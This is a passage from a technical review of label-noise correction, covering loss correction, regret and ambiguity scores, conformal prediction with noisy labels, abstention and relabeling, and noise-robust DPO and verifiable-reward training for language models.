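| Intensive-care mortality | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 17.3% | 5.8% |
| Seriously ill patients | 44.2% | 33.9% | 19.6% | 24.3% | 12.1% |

On average error, the correction performed as its theorem guarantees. For the mortality data, the corrected model's error barely changed as the labels got worse, at 19.0%, 19.1% and 19.4% for the three noise levels. Without correction, the error rose from 19.5% to 33.2%. Correction also helped neural networks at the highest noise level, lowering their mortality error from 24.0% to 18.9%. At lower noise levels the improvements were small, and in a few cases correction increased the error. On the eICU data with 20% of positives flipped, for example, it raised the neural network's error from 18.6% to 19.2%.

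The two models in each pair had the same regret. Nagaraj and colleagues present this as empirical support for Proposition 3, but the two-case argument shows that the regret had to be the same, because they evaluated both models on the same noise draw. The fall in overreliance is the informative result.

The published overreliance figures do not fit the paper's definition of overreliance as a share of all examples. Under that definition, overreliance could never exceed regret, but the published figures for the eICU data are 22.6% for overreliance and 19.7% for regret. The overreliance figures instead match the share of apparently correct predictions that are wrong. We can calculate the shares of all patients from the published error rates, as shown here for the mortality data.

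| Share of all patients, mortality data, 40% of positives flipped | Noise ignored | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction looks right but is wrong | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Prediction looks wrong but is right | 7.0% | 15.5% |
| Regret | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Apparent error, judged by the records | 27.7% | 30.9% |

This is the same exchange as in the clinic. The corrected model is much more accurate, but it looks worse against the records.

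In the lung cancer data, the overreliance cases are deaths that the model failed to predict, since everyone in the dataset has cancer and the label is death within five years. Nagaraj and colleagues incorrectly describe these cases as cancers that the model missed.

In the mortality data, 52.2% of patients were susceptible when only 5% of positive labels had flipped, and this rose to 59.8% and 69.5% as the noise increased. Susceptibility depends on how common the outcome is, because it counts every negative record. The published figures imply that about half of the examples in each dataset were positive, whereas only 12.8% of patients in the original mortality data died. At that death rate, flipping 40% of positives would make a smaller share of labels wrong (a regret of 5.1%) but leave more patients with a label that might be wrong (a susceptibility of 92.3%).

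### What should count as an apparent mistake

For a model trained with backward correction, Nagaraj and colleagues define an anticipated mistake differently, as the corrected 0-1 loss. This definition does not work as written because the corrected losses in the clinic are −0.67, 0, 1 and 1.67, while an actual mistake is always 0 or 1. The two can therefore differ even when nothing is wrong.

Taken literally, the definition would assign regret to every ill person in the clinic and to no one else. An ill person with a positive record has a corrected loss of −0.67 or 1.67, never 0 or 1. An ill person with a negative record is given the loss a healthy person would have, which is always the opposite of their true loss. Any classifier would therefore have a regret of 53.3%, the prevalence of the disease.

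The experiments evidently used the raw records instead. The corrected loss is right on average, so for the corrected mortality model it should be close to the true error of 19.4%, but the published anticipated error is 30.9%.

The clinic also has a better guide to the truth than the raw records. A person in group A with a negative record has a 36/46, or 78%, chance of being ill. Every ill person has a better than even chance of a correct record, but group A contains so many ill people and so few healthy ones that most of its negative records are false. If the clinic judged each prediction by the more likely true label, it would treat everyone in group A as ill and accept the records in groups B and C. It would then be wrong about 10 people in A, 24 in B and 4 in C, and regret would fall from 21.3% to 12.7%.

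In general, let q be the probability that a label flipped, given the features and the recorded label. Judging by the recorded label gives an expected regret of q. Judging by the more likely label gives the smaller of q and 1 − q, and no other way of judging does better. Nagaraj and colleagues write that one can avoid regret only by predicting less or by removing noise. Changing the group A records could count as removing noise, but it needs no new labels. The clinic only has to combine T with the clean posterior, which a well-trained corrected model provides.

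Proposition 3 therefore holds for predictions judged by their records, but that rate is not the lowest possible. Any rule leaves some regret if q is strictly between 0 and 1 for some people.

### Is correction the same as training on the likeliest noise draw?

Nagaraj and colleagues use the term hedging for training that minimizes the expected loss over all the noise draws that could have produced the data. According to Proposition 4, this is equivalent to training on one particular draw, in which labels with q above 1/2 are flipped and the rest are unchanged. If that were true, a corrected model would in effect be trained on a single guess about which labels were flipped, and that guess would almost certainly be wrong for some labels.

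Group B is a counterexample. Its recorded positive labels are always correct, and each recorded negative label is wrong with probability 0.375. Since every label is more likely to be right than wrong, the most likely draw has no flips in group B, and 36% of the labels stay positive. A model trained on those labels predicts negative for the group, while one trained with backward correction predicts positive.

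Across the whole clinic, the most likely draw changes every negative record in group A to positive and leaves B and C unchanged. A model trained on this draw predicts positive for A and negative for B and C. The uncorrected model makes the same predictions, so the error rate is the same 26.7%.

The proof's error is in how it finds the best prediction. It minimizes the expected loss separately for each combination of features and record, which implies that the model should repeat the record whenever q is below 1/2. But a classifier takes only the features as input, so it has to give the same prediction to the 36 people with positive records and the 64 with negative ones. Of these 100 people, 36 + 24 = 60 are ill.

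A network that memorized every record could give the records different predictions, but Proposition 4 would still fail for the correction of Natarajan and colleagues. In group A, a memorizing network lowers its corrected loss by repeating each negative record, while the most likely draw flips those records. The proof uses a different corrected loss, which replaces the 0-1 loss with the probability that the prediction is wrong, given the features and the record. For a positive prediction in group B, this loss is 0 for a positive record and 0.625 for a negative one, compared with −0.67 and 1 under backward correction. Both average 0.40 over the group, so the two losses have the same average for any classifier that uses only the features, even though they differ on individual records.

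The clinical experiment also contradicts the proposition in its simplest form, where q depends only on the recorded label. When half the patients are positive and 40% of the positive labels flip to negative, about 29% of the patients recorded as negative are actually positive. Because this is below half, the most likely draw has no flips, and training on it is the same as ignoring the noise. Yet on the mortality data, correction reduced the error from 33.2% to 19.4%.

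The failure occurs because the most likely draw is very atypical. It has no flips in group B, while a real draw has about 24 for every 100 people. Loss correction works because it accounts for those flips without identifying whose labels were flipped.

### How much of the noise draw anyone can recover

Nagaraj and colleagues conclude more broadly from Proposition 4 that nobody can work out the true noise draw from the records, and this does hold in the clinic. Even the best guess, that all 64 negative records in group B are correct, has a probability of 0.625⁶⁴, which is less than one in ten trillion. If the clinic knew that exactly 24 of these records were false, about 250 quadrillion sets of 24 people would be equally likely.

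Nagaraj and colleagues state that the probability of matching the true draw goes to zero as the dataset grows. They refer to an appendix for the proof, but the appendix does not contain it. For independent flips, the probability of getting every label right is a product with one factor per example, which shrinks to zero if enough of those factors stay clearly below 1.

That condition fails if the features determine the class, because q is then always 0 or 1 and a perfect classifier would reveal every flip. Nagaraj and colleagues cite Liu when they state that no meaningful guarantee is possible for individual predictions, but Liu assumes that the features determine the class. In that setting, enough independent labels for an example can reveal its true class, whereas in group B other people's records cannot do this.

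Photographs are much closer to Liu's setting than to the clinic's. To find wrong labels, Li and colleagues look at how each training example would change the network, and flag the example if the pattern of changes fits another class better than the recorded one. In one set of tests on networks that had already fitted their wrong labels, this method found 31% to 72% of the errors, and 94% to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. So it recovered much of the noise draw without any clean labels.

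It did much worse on the errors that are easiest to make. On CIFAR-10H, it found 39% of the wrong labels when at least 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, and 11% to 18% when fewer had. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the wrong labels that named a class from a different broad category than the true class, but 28% of those that named a class from the same category. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels that Li and colleagues had changed to a random species and 49% of those they had changed to a related species.

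These images have a definite class, so a better method might find more of the errors. No method could do this in group B, because people who are ill have the same features and records as people who are not.

### Does regret add anything to the noise rate?

The regret rate, as Nagaraj and colleagues measure it, equals the flip rate, so reporting it for each model does not help compare methods. No change to the loss, the model or the amount of data can lower it. A developer who knows the noise rates and the prevalence can calculate it before training anything.

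Nagaraj and colleagues still see several reasons to measure regret. It shows that the developer cannot correctly check about a fifth of the predictions, even on the training data, which an error rate of 19.4% alone would not reveal. Some later analyses depend on those checks, such as methods that explain why a model made a mistake. Regret also has a separate value for each person, which can help decide which cases to label again or leave to a doctor. Nagaraj and colleagues propose a score called ambiguity for ranking people by regret.

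The value for each person is the most useful part of their account. In the clinic, a negative record has a 78% chance of being false in group A, 37.5% in B and 4% in C. If the clinic could retest only some of its patients, it would start with group A to correct as many labels as possible. To find the best classifier's mistakes, it would instead retest people in group B with negative records, where 62.5% of the predictions are wrong. So the people most likely to have a wrong label can be different from those most likely to have a wrong prediction.

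Susceptibility is much less useful because it does not distinguish a 4% chance from a 78% chance. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of cases. They argue that the missed cases undermine the value of screening, since any patient who tests negative may have the disease. The 91% of patients who test negative are all susceptible, but only 1.1% of them are ill. A negative result therefore lowers a patient's risk from 10% to 1.1%, which many doctors would consider valuable.

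### People who are not in the training data

Most models are used on people who were not in the training data and who have no recorded label to compare with a prediction. For a new patient in group B, a positive prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong even if the model was trained on perfect labels. Nagaraj and colleagues warn that even a model with 99% accuracy can misclassify anyone because of label noise. For new patients, the outcome is often uncertain enough that any of them could be misclassified even without label noise.

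The noise draw can still affect new patients through the model that it produces. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, study a similar effect when the training labels are correct but the outcomes are partly random, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. They imagine drawing the outcomes again for the same people and retraining the model. They also use the word "regret", but for the variance of a person's predicted probability across such draws. For logistic regression this variance is approximately

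p²(1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x, where H = Σ p_j(1 − p_j) x_j x_jᵀ

Here p is the person's probability and the sum runs over the training examples. Under mild conditions the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If people fall into separate groups with one probability each, the variance is p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of training examples in the person's own group. Predictions for a small group are therefore unstable even in a large dataset.

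With 100 clean labels in group B, the predicted probability would have a variance of 0.24/100 and a typical error of about 5 percentage points. With the clinic's noisy records and forward correction, the variance rises to 0.64/100 and the typical error to 8 points. In about one draw in ten, the prediction would fall below 1/2 and every new patient in group B would get the wrong decision. With clean labels, this would happen in fewer than one draw in fifty. With 10,000 noisy records, the typical error is 0.8 points and the decision is practically certain to be right. More data removes the influence of the noise draw on new patients, but each of them still has a 60% probability of being ill.

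George and colleagues also estimated this variance for 13 million US home loans, using a model that predicts missed payments. For 98% of the loans it was below 0.0001, which means the prediction would typically change by less than one percentage point. For a few it was much larger, up to 0.022, or about 15 points. Borrowers who had actually missed payments were more likely to be among the unstable cases. All of these figures are estimates, because nobody can rerun the loans. In tests with known answers, the method usually underestimated the variance for the most unstable group of people in one dataset.

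*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates two sources of this instability in decision trees, which sort people into groups by a series of questions. New labels can change the predicted probability within a group, which the paper calls leaf regret, or they can change the questions and therefore the groups, which it calls structural regret.

Even if a prediction of 60% is exact for group B, it may not describe any one member. Half of the group might have an unrecorded trait that raises their risk to 90%, while the other half has a risk of 30%. The records would look the same as if everyone's risk were 60%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data cannot settle a single person's probability because each person has only one outcome, so we can measure only averages over sufficiently large groups. The same person belongs to many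 groups with different averages, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys several accounts of what a single person's risk could mean and finds all of them unsatisfactory to some degree. It also points out that a valid forecast depends on the information it takes into account.

The clinic could reduce the uncertainty for new patients by measuring the missing trait. It could then predict positive for people at 90% and negative for people at 30%, which would lower the error rate in group B from 40% to 20%. No correction of the labels could achieve that with group membership as the only feature.

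*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) names two conditions for predicting individual outcomes accurately. People's risks must be close to 0 or 1, and the model must distinguish the high risks from the low ones. Loss correction can help with the second condition but has no effect on the first. The commentary adds that predictions can greatly benefit people collectively without being very accurate for individuals, as medicine has shown. If the clinic offers a follow-up test to everyone in group B, it reaches all 60 ill people in every 100 but also tests 40 healthy ones. The clinic can decide whether that is worthwhile without knowing which 40 are healthy.

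## Methods that estimate uncertainty for individual cases

The clinic can estimate how likely each patient's label is to be wrong, but it cannot find out from its records which labels are wrong. Other methods retrain the model many times to see which predictions stay the same, or give a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction.

### The probability that a record is wrong

Bayes' rule gave the earlier figures for the share of the clinic's negative records that are wrong: 78% in group A, 37.5% in group B and 4% in group C. For any pair of noise rates and a person with features x, the formula is

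P(flipped | x, negative) = e₊η(x) / [e₊η(x) + (1 − e₋)(1 − η(x))]

The clean posterior η(x) has to come from a model that has not memorized the records. A network that assigns zero probability of illness to everyone with a negative record would also assign zero probability to any of those records being wrong.

The probabilities depend heavily on the assumed noise rates. If the clinic assumed that its records miss 20% of ill people instead of 40%, the three probabilities would fall to 0.29, 0.14 and 0.02. For group A, every probability from 0 to 1 follows from some pair of noise rates that fits the records perfectly, so the records alone do not narrow the answer.

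For class-conditional noise, Nagaraj and colleagues use a simpler version that replaces η(x) with the prevalence. (Their published formula has a misprinted index in the denominator.) In the clinic, this version gives 0.213/0.68, or 31%, for every negative record. That is the correct average over all negative records, but much too low for group A and much too high for group C.

### Retraining on plausible clean datasets

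The ambiguity score of Nagaraj and colleagues estimates how often a model would be wrong about a person if the labels had been clean. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each training example, flip the recorded label at random with its probability of being wrong. The result is one noise draw that could have produced the records.
2. Discard the draw if its share of flips is too far from the expected share. By default the two may differ by at most 10% of the expected value.
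3. Train a model on the labels that the draw implies.
4. Repeat until there are m models. A person's ambiguity is the share of models whose prediction differs from the person's label in that model's own dataset.

Step 2, the plausibility filter, is meant to stop a few unusual draws from distorting an estimate based on a small number of models. If 10% of labels are expected to flip and the tolerance is 20%, the filter keeps draws in which between 8% and 12% of labels flip. For 10,000 examples and 20% uniform noise, Nagaraj and colleagues calculate that a tolerance of 6% is enough to include the true draw with 90% probability.

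With plenty of data, nearly every model retrained for the clinic would predict positive for groups A and B and negative for C. The ambiguity scores would then be as follows.

| Group and record | Chance that the record is wrong | Ambiguity | Ambiguity using 31% for every negative record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negative | 78% | 22% | 69% |
| B, negative | 38% | 63% | 69% |
| C, negative | 4% | 4% | 31% |
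| C, positive | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A or B, positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third column is the probability that the best classifier is wrong about the person. This is useful, but it ranks people differently from the second column. Nagaraj and colleagues nevertheless present ambiguity as a way to rank people by regret, which they equate with the chance of a wrong record. Ambiguity equals the chance q that the record is wrong when the models agree with the record, but it equals 1 − q when they contradict it, so among those records the most doubtful get the lowest scores.

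Proposition 5 in their paper is meant to guarantee the ranking. It states that if a model is right about a person more often than not, a higher noise rate means higher ambiguity. The proof writes ambiguity as

(1 − 2e) P(Ŷ ≠ y) + e

where e is the probability that the model is wrong about the person, y is the true label and Ŷ is the label in the sampled dataset. It then assumes that P(Ŷ ≠ y) rises with the noise rate, which the paper calls "intuitively true". For a person whose record really is wrong, the opposite holds, because a higher q makes the sampling more likely to restore the true label. Averaged over people with the same features and record, P(Ŷ ≠ y) is 2q(1 − q), which rises only until q reaches 1/2. It is 0.34 for negative records in group A and 0.47 in group B, although the records in A are twice as likely to be wrong.

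The last column of the table shows the effect of using the prevalence instead of each group's own risk. Groups A and B become indistinguishable, and the supposedly clean datasets contain many errors. About 35% of group C would be labeled positive in them, compared with a true share of 10%.

The method also needs models that do not memorize their training labels. If each network's predictions matched every label in its own dataset, everyone's ambiguity would be zero.

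### What ambiguity achieved in experiments

Nagaraj and colleagues used the score for two tasks on one of their cardiogenic shock datasets, with logistic regression and noise that affected only positive labels. In the first task, 40% of the positive labels were flipped. Dropping the 20% of training examples with the highest ambiguity before retraining gave an error on clean test labels 14.9% lower than dropping examples by the model's predicted probability.

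A method can produce this kind of improvement without finding the wrong labels. If the clinic dropped the 60 most ambiguous of 300 records, it would lose the six positive records in group C, all correctly labeled, and 54 negative records in group B, about 34 of them correctly labeled, so two thirds of the discarded labels would be correct. A model trained on the remaining records would still make the best decision for every group, because most of the remaining group B records are positive. But its probabilities would be wrong, with 0.78 for group B and 0 for group C.

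The second task was abstention, where the model leaves some cases to a doctor. The noise rate was 20%, and the model abstained on 40% of test patients. Choosing those patients by ambiguity rather than by predicted probability gave 6.6% less error and 5.9% less regret on the remaining patients.

Computing ambiguity for a new patient requires a noisy label for that patient, such as the result of a cheap test. The predicted probability does not use that label, so part of the advantage may come from the extra test. The clinic could use such a test more directly by combining each person's record with the group's risk and predicting the more likely label, which would reduce its error rate from 20% to 12.7% without any abstention. Neither experiment compared ambiguity with a probability from Bayes' rule, so neither shows that retraining many models is worth the effort.

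A third experiment concerned enhancers, segments of DNA that regulate genes. The dataset has 992 laboratory results, each labeled positive if it was statistically significant. Nagaraj and colleagues used disagreement instead of ambiguity. Disagreement is the share of retrained models whose prediction differs from the main model's, and it can be computed without a label for the new case. When the model skipped the least certain 20% of experiments, the share of successes among the rest was 10.7% higher than with predicted probabilities.

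The noise model in that experiment is questionable. It treats each enhancer experiment's p-value as the probability that an ineffective segment would give a significant result. That probability is the significance threshold chosen in advance, so it doesn't vary with the p-value. The model also ignores real enhancers that the enhancer experiments missed.

Nagaraj and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a correct noise model. They suggest assuming a higher noise rate to be cautious, or widening the plausibility filter. If the clinic assumed that 20% of ill people were missed, widening the filter would not be enough. The clinic would expect 12% of its negative records to be wrong, and even the widest filter would accept at most 24%, while the true figure is 31%.

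### Sets of labels instead of single predictions

Conformal prediction gives each person a set of possible labels and controls how often the sets contain the true one. The usual version works with any trained model:

1. Set aside some labeled examples that the model was not trained on, called the calibration data.
2. Give each example a score that is high when its label looks unlikely to the model, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.
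3. For a coverage target of 1 − α, find the threshold that at least this share of the calibration scores do not exceed, with a small adjustment for sample size.
4. For a new person, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the calibration labels are clean and the new person comes from the same population, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will be larger.

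Wrong calibration labels usually make the prediction sets too large, because the model tends to give a wrong label a low probability, which raises the threshold. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with CIFAR-10H labels from single annotators, about 5% of them wrong. The sets contained the true label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target. They also prove that, under uniform noise, coverage stays at or above the target if the classifier ranks the classes in the right order for every input and the score is of a common type.

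They conclude that correction is unnecessary except in pathological cases, but in one of their experiments, coverage fell below the target when they moved labels from the rarest class to the most common one. They describe this kind of noise as not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may record rare abnormal cases as normal, so their conclusion is hard to accept for medical data. They also prove that for any noise there is some score that reduces coverage.

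The clinic can go wrong in both directions. The next table uses a target of 85% and unlimited calibration data.

| Model and calibration labels | Group A | Group B | Group C | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected model, clean labels | positive | both | negative | 93.3% |
| Corrected model, noisy labels | both | both | both | 100% |
| Uncorrected model, noisy labels | both | negative | negative | 76.7% |
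| Corrected model, noisy labels adjusted with T | positive | both | negative | 93.3% |
| Uncorrected model, noisy labels adjusted with T | both | both | negative | 96.7% |

Coverage exceeds the target in some rows because three groups allow only a few different thresholds. In the second row, the sets always contain the true label but give the doctor no information. In the third, the sets look valid because they contain 86% of the recorded labels, but they omit the true label for every ill person in group B.

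In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) explain the shift in coverage with a coverage inflation factor, which is the true share of scores below the threshold minus the noisy share. Coverage exceeds the target if this factor is positive on average and can fall short if it is negative. They calibrate each class separately, aiming for the same coverage among the true members of every class. Under class-conditional noise, ordinary calibration then keeps coverage from falling below the target if each label's score tends to be lower for true members of that class than for members of any other.

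### Using T to adjust the threshold

The adjustment is backward correction applied to coverage instead of loss. Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*, estimate the true coverage at a threshold t as

Σ_k Σ_l (T⁻¹)_lk P(Ỹ = l and the score of label k is at most t)

Every quantity here comes from T or from the noisy calibration data. The program uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate reaches 1 − α plus a margin for sampling error. If no threshold qualifies, it includes every label.

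In the fourth row of the table, a person in group A whose set is {positive} counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, if the record is positive and as 0 if it is negative. The 54 positive records among the group's 100 people therefore add up to 90, the number who are ill. Group B contributes 100, and group C contributes 94 − 6 × 0.67 = 90. The total is 280 out of 300, or 93.3%, which is the true coverage. As with backward correction, one person's value is not meaningful on its own.

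The guarantee requires class-conditional noise and a known, invertible T, but it holds however accurate the model is. A less accurate model produces larger sets, as the last row of the table shows. For uniform noise, the margin is at most √(π/2n), or 1.3 percentage points with 10,000 calibration examples, whatever the number of classes. The method of Sesia and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee because it covers each true class separately. Its margin depends on the size of the smallest class.

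Sesia and colleagues describe the noise by the probability of each true class given the recorded one (T gives the reverse), and show how to estimate it from a small clean sample. On CIFAR-10H, ordinary prediction sets were larger than necessary. The sets adjusted for label noise kept valid coverage and shrank as the calibration data grew, even though the method assumed that every wrong label was equally likely.

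Later tests found an effect in the same direction. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) compared ordinary and adjusted sets on California census data with 20% contamination. The adjustment lowered coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and the average set size from 1.54 labels to 1.47. The method of Sesia and colleagues raised coverage in the worst-covered class at all three noise levels tested, so ordinary sets can be too large on average and still cover one class less well.

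*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) predicted ranges for numerical outcomes and found that understating the noise level made the ranges too wide, while overstating it made them too narrow. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) updates the threshold as each new example arrives. It removes the coverage error caused by uniform noise, but again only when the noise rate is known.

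### Why coverage is not a promise to each person

The coverage guarantee holds on average across people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall. The statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. In the third row of the table above, the sets cover everyone in group A but only 40% of group B.

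A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds at their own x. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proves that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the population, even with clean labels. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − ε at almost every x for every possible distribution, its prediction set must include each label with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. With two classes and a 90% guarantee, the set contains at least 1.8 labels on average, so most people get both.

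Exact combinations of continuous measurements, such as blood values, never repeat, so the data contain no one with the new patient's exact features. Without an assumption that similar people have similar risks, the true label for that patient could be anything, and a method that guarantees coverage for patients with those features has to allow for every label.

Weakening the guarantee slightly does not help much. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage in every subgroup containing at least a tenth of the population. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. But this approach gives very wide prediction ranges, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

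Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. Vovk's result does not apply to values of x that occur with positive probability, such as A, B and C, so the clinic could calibrate each group separately if it had enough data and the right T for each. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that coverage at each x can also be achieved in the limit of unlimited data. Other work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), pursues weaker targets for finite samples.

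Even if coverage were exact within a group, some people would get the wrong answer. The set {positive} covers 90% of group A, but the other 10%, who are healthy, get the same set. In group B, any coverage target above 60% requires giving at least some people a set with both labels.

### Abstention and relabeling

Two older remedies are letting the model decline some cases and getting better labels for some people. The table compares all five approaches.

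| Method | What it needs | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior flip probability | Noise rates, clean posterior, a record for the person | The share of wrong records among people with the same features and record |
| Ambiguity | A noise model, a record for the person, many retrained models that do not memorize | An estimate of how often such models are wrong about the person |
| Conformal sets | Separate calibration data and T | Coverage at a chosen rate, averaged over everyone or over chosen groups |
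| Abstention | A reliable ranking of cases and someone to handle the declined ones | A lower error rate on the accepted cases |
| Relabeling | A better test or more annotators | The true label of each person relabeled, if the new source is reliable |

De Juan and colleagues define the standard form of selective classification as minimizing the error rate on accepted cases while accepting at least a chosen share of all cases. If the clinic's corrected model made no predictions for group B, its error rate on the cases it accepted would fall from 20% to 10%.

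The uncorrected model would decline to predict for the wrong people. Its predicted probability of illness is 0.54 for group A and 0.36 for group B, so it appears least certain about A. If it declined to predict for A, it would still be wrong about 35% of the people in B and C. Abstention therefore depends on correct probabilities, which loss correction can help supply. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studies the related problem of adjusting a network's confidence with noisy validation labels, which matters when hospitals send only low-confidence images to a physician. The thesis reports that this adjustment is more sensitive to label noise than training is, and uses an estimated noise model to recover the confidence that clean labels would have given.

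Relabeling is the only one of the five that adds information about the person's true class. Posterior flip probabilities make it more efficient by showing which labels are most likely to be wrong. Among 300 of the clinic's patients, 204 have a negative record, and 64 of those are ill. If the clinic could give a perfect test to only 100 of the 204, choosing them at random would find about 31 of the wrong records. Testing all 46 in group A first and then 54 in group B would find about 56.

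Repeating the same rapid test would remove much less uncertainty. A positive result would prove that the person is ill, but someone in group A with two negative results would still have a 59% chance of being ill, even if the two tests' errors were independent.

Software can do some of the cleaning when the features nearly determine the class. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9% in a calibration dataset that Sesia and colleagues had used. Conformal sets calibrated on the cleaned labels were smaller at every sample size and still covered more than 90% of the true labels.

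## Loss correction in the training of language models

Language models learn part of their behavior from labels that can be wrong. A person may mark the worse of two answers as the better one, and a program that checks answers may reject a correct one. Researchers have applied loss correction to both kinds of label.

### Preferences between two answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using a person's choice of the better answer as the label. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, compared with the probabilities that the model gave them before this training. If the person chose answer a over answer b, the loss is

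log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]

Here π stands for the current model's probabilities and π₀ for the starting model's, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. The loss is the logistic loss with m as the score, so 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the predicted probability that a person prefers a.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same probability ε, below 1/2. This is uniform noise, with e₊ = e₋ = ε. Swapping the two answers changes m to −m, so backward correction gives

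[(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) − ε log(1 + exp(m))] / (1 − 2ε) = log(1 + exp(−m)) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

By the general proof for backward correction, the average of this loss over the flips is the clean loss.

Uniform noise did not change the best decisions in the clinic, but it does affect DPO, which depends on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. If 90% of people prefer a to b and 40% of labels flip, only 58% of the labels favor a. With β = 1, training on clean labels would multiply the model's odds of giving a rather than b by 9, while training on the noisy labels would multiply them by only 1.4.

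An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, adds the losses for the two possible labels with weights 1 − ε and ε. This in effect applies the noise a second time, so the loss would be lowest at 51.6% instead of 58%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also reject a third loss as biased and leave it out of their experiments. It mixes the model's predicted probabilities with weights 1 − ε and ε before taking the logarithm. But this is forward correction, so its minimum is at the correct 90%.

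As with the clinic's records, the data alone do not determine the flip rate ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice.

They bound how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible. For a model with d parameters whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalizing constant, the shortfall after n pairs is of order

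(1 / (1 − 2ε)) √(d/n)

if the starting model's answers cover the features well. Matching the bound for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 25 times as many when 40% flip. For neural networks, their bound on the error in the parameters includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

In one experiment, GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a separate sentiment model scored how positive the continuations were. With 40% of the preferences flipped, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the corrected loss, which matched the score of DPO trained on clean labels. The test fit the theory's assumptions closely because the flips were random and the experimenters had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. On real dialogue preferences, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, Llama-2-7b's win rate improved by 51.2% over the starting model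 with the corrected loss and by 45.8% with DPO.

More recent methods often drop the single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the content and on how the two answers compare. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own margin between the answers to treat each pair as correctly labeled, flipped or tied. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) still uses a single flip rate, with another unbiased loss.

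### An imperfect checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Different checkers make different kinds of mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. On one set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

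If we treat the answer's true correctness as the clean label and the verdict as the noisy one, e₊ is the share of right answers that fail (false negatives) and e₋ is the share of wrong answers that pass (false positives). Backward correction replaces the reward with

(verdict − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. The correction then gives each pass a value of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each fail a value of −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The next table applies these values to 100 answers, 30 of them right.

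| Answers | Pass (1.29 each) | Fail (−0.14 each) | Total corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 right | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 70 wrong | 7 | 63 | 0 |

The totals are the same as with a perfect checker, although 13 of the verdicts are wrong.

### Correction as a change of step size

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the average reward for a question from each reward for that question, which cancels any constant added to all the rewards. In the example, the corrected reward is the verdict divided by 0.7, minus a constant. The constant cancels, so the correction only multiplies the training signal by 1.43.

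GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels even this factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore either skips the division or divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that true verdicts would give.

Where the factor remains, it acts like a higher learning rate combined with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this imbalance lowers the accuracy at which training settles. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that, without such a penalty, random errors mainly slow learning as long as 1 − e₊ − e₋ is positive. But in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, the loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computation.

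The factor is the same for every question, so an error in the estimated rates changes only the size of the training steps, provided the estimates sum to less than 1. Such an error does less harm here than in the clinic, where it could change which patients the model classified as ill.

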